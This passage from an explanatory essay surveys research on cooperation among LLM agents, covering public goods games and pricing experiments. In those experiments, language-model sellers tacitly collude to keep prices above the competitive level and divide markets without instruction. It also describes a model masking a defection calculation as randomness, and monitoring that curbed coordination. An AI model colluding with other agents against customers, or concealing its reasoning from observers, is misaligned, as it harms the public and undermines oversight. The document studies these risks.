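Larger groups make cooperation harder still. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also had models write strategies, for games with many players who can't communicate and see only how many others cooperated. When simulated users imitated more successful users, selfish strategies took over in the larger groups and nearly everyone ended up worse off.

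The public goods game in this study shows why cooperation is harder in larger groups. The game doubles each contribution and splits it equally among all players, so a player gets back half of each unit they contribute in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. A player in the larger group also can't tell who defected, and can punish the defector only by no longer contributing, which hurts everyone. Two superintelligences could threaten each other with tit-for-tat, but thousands of anonymous ones would need some other way to enforce cooperation.

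### Sellers that keep prices high

Some AI agents have cooperated very successfully at their customers' expense. Two competing sellers face something much like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since each could gain for a while by undercutting the other.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and tracks how well each one works. They learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again. But they needed long training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

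Language models can set prices without being trained for each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for competing firms. Each model was given both firms' past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximize long-term profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding, and the models weren't told that their competitor was a computer. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

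Prices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions again emphasized long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would have. When the models were told that a lower price could increase sales, they set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The models' written reasoning often included concerns about price wars. To test whether these concerns affected prices, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced a model's reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, and the model then charged more.

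High prices alone don't prove that sellers are cooperating. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that in a cartel, a firm that undercuts the others must expect them to punish it. If nobody would retaliate, a seller with high prices may be missing an opportunity to profit by undercutting the others, and a more capable seller might take it. Fish and colleagues found that low prices tended to follow a competitor's low prices, as one would expect if the sellers were punishing each other, but this is indirect evidence.

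The models in these experiments communicated only through their prices. In another experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models selling several products divided the market between them without being told to. By contrast, the human firms in one of Agranov's examples had to keep talking to keep their prices high. Banning messages between AI sellers therefore wouldn't reliably prevent collusion, although it might help in some markets. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a study in which monitoring the agents and restricting their messages reduced coordination in auctions. It also cites one in which telling agents not to collude was unreliable but enforcing the rule worked.

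Collusion is also harder with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a fairly small model took an average of 195 rounds to reach stable collusion with two sellers and 542 with four. With five, it failed to reach stable collusion within 1,000 rounds. More capable agents might collude in larger groups, especially if they could sign contracts with each other. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could help agents collude against everyone else.

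### What a score reveals about an agent

A model told to maximize its own points in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is following its instructions correctly when it defects, so CoopEval's results don't show that recent models are selfish. Similarly, taking an opponent's pieces in chess isn't evidence that a player would steal.

Cooperation can be just as misleading. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that defecting would give it a higher payoff, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This would look like partial kindness to anyone who saw only its moves. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemmas but about half the time in CoopEval's. Differences in the wording, payoffs or model version could have contributed to this gap, so we can't infer from either figure how cooperative GPT-4o is in general.

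The experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues comes closer to measuring what models do by default, because it didn't give them a goal. But the researchers caution against treating the models' behavior as evidence of intentions or moral reasoning. The tokens were worth nothing to the models, and a model might have guessed it was supposed to act like a player in an economics experiment.

The CoopEval games also don't test the argument that exact replicas should cooperate. Some matches paired a model with itself, but the prompts described the opponent only as another player.

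These experiments show more about the effects of the instructions than about the models' own goals. If people tell their agents to get the best deal possible, more capable agents will probably be better at noticing when betrayal would benefit them, and may also be better at designing contracts that remove the benefit. Which ability matters more depends on whether the agents can enforce a contract. In CoopEval, the researchers' software carried out every payment and followed every mediator's plan, and none of the models could tamper with it. Two superintelligences would first need a neutral computer that both could trust.

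An agent that values others' welfare as an end in itself might cooperate even without contracts or other incentives, but researchers can't detect such an agent with a test in which they tell it to maximize its own points. They also can't use a high score under contracts to distinguish it from an agent that would defect as soon as the contract ended. To tell the two apart, they would have to remove the contract without the agents suspecting a test.
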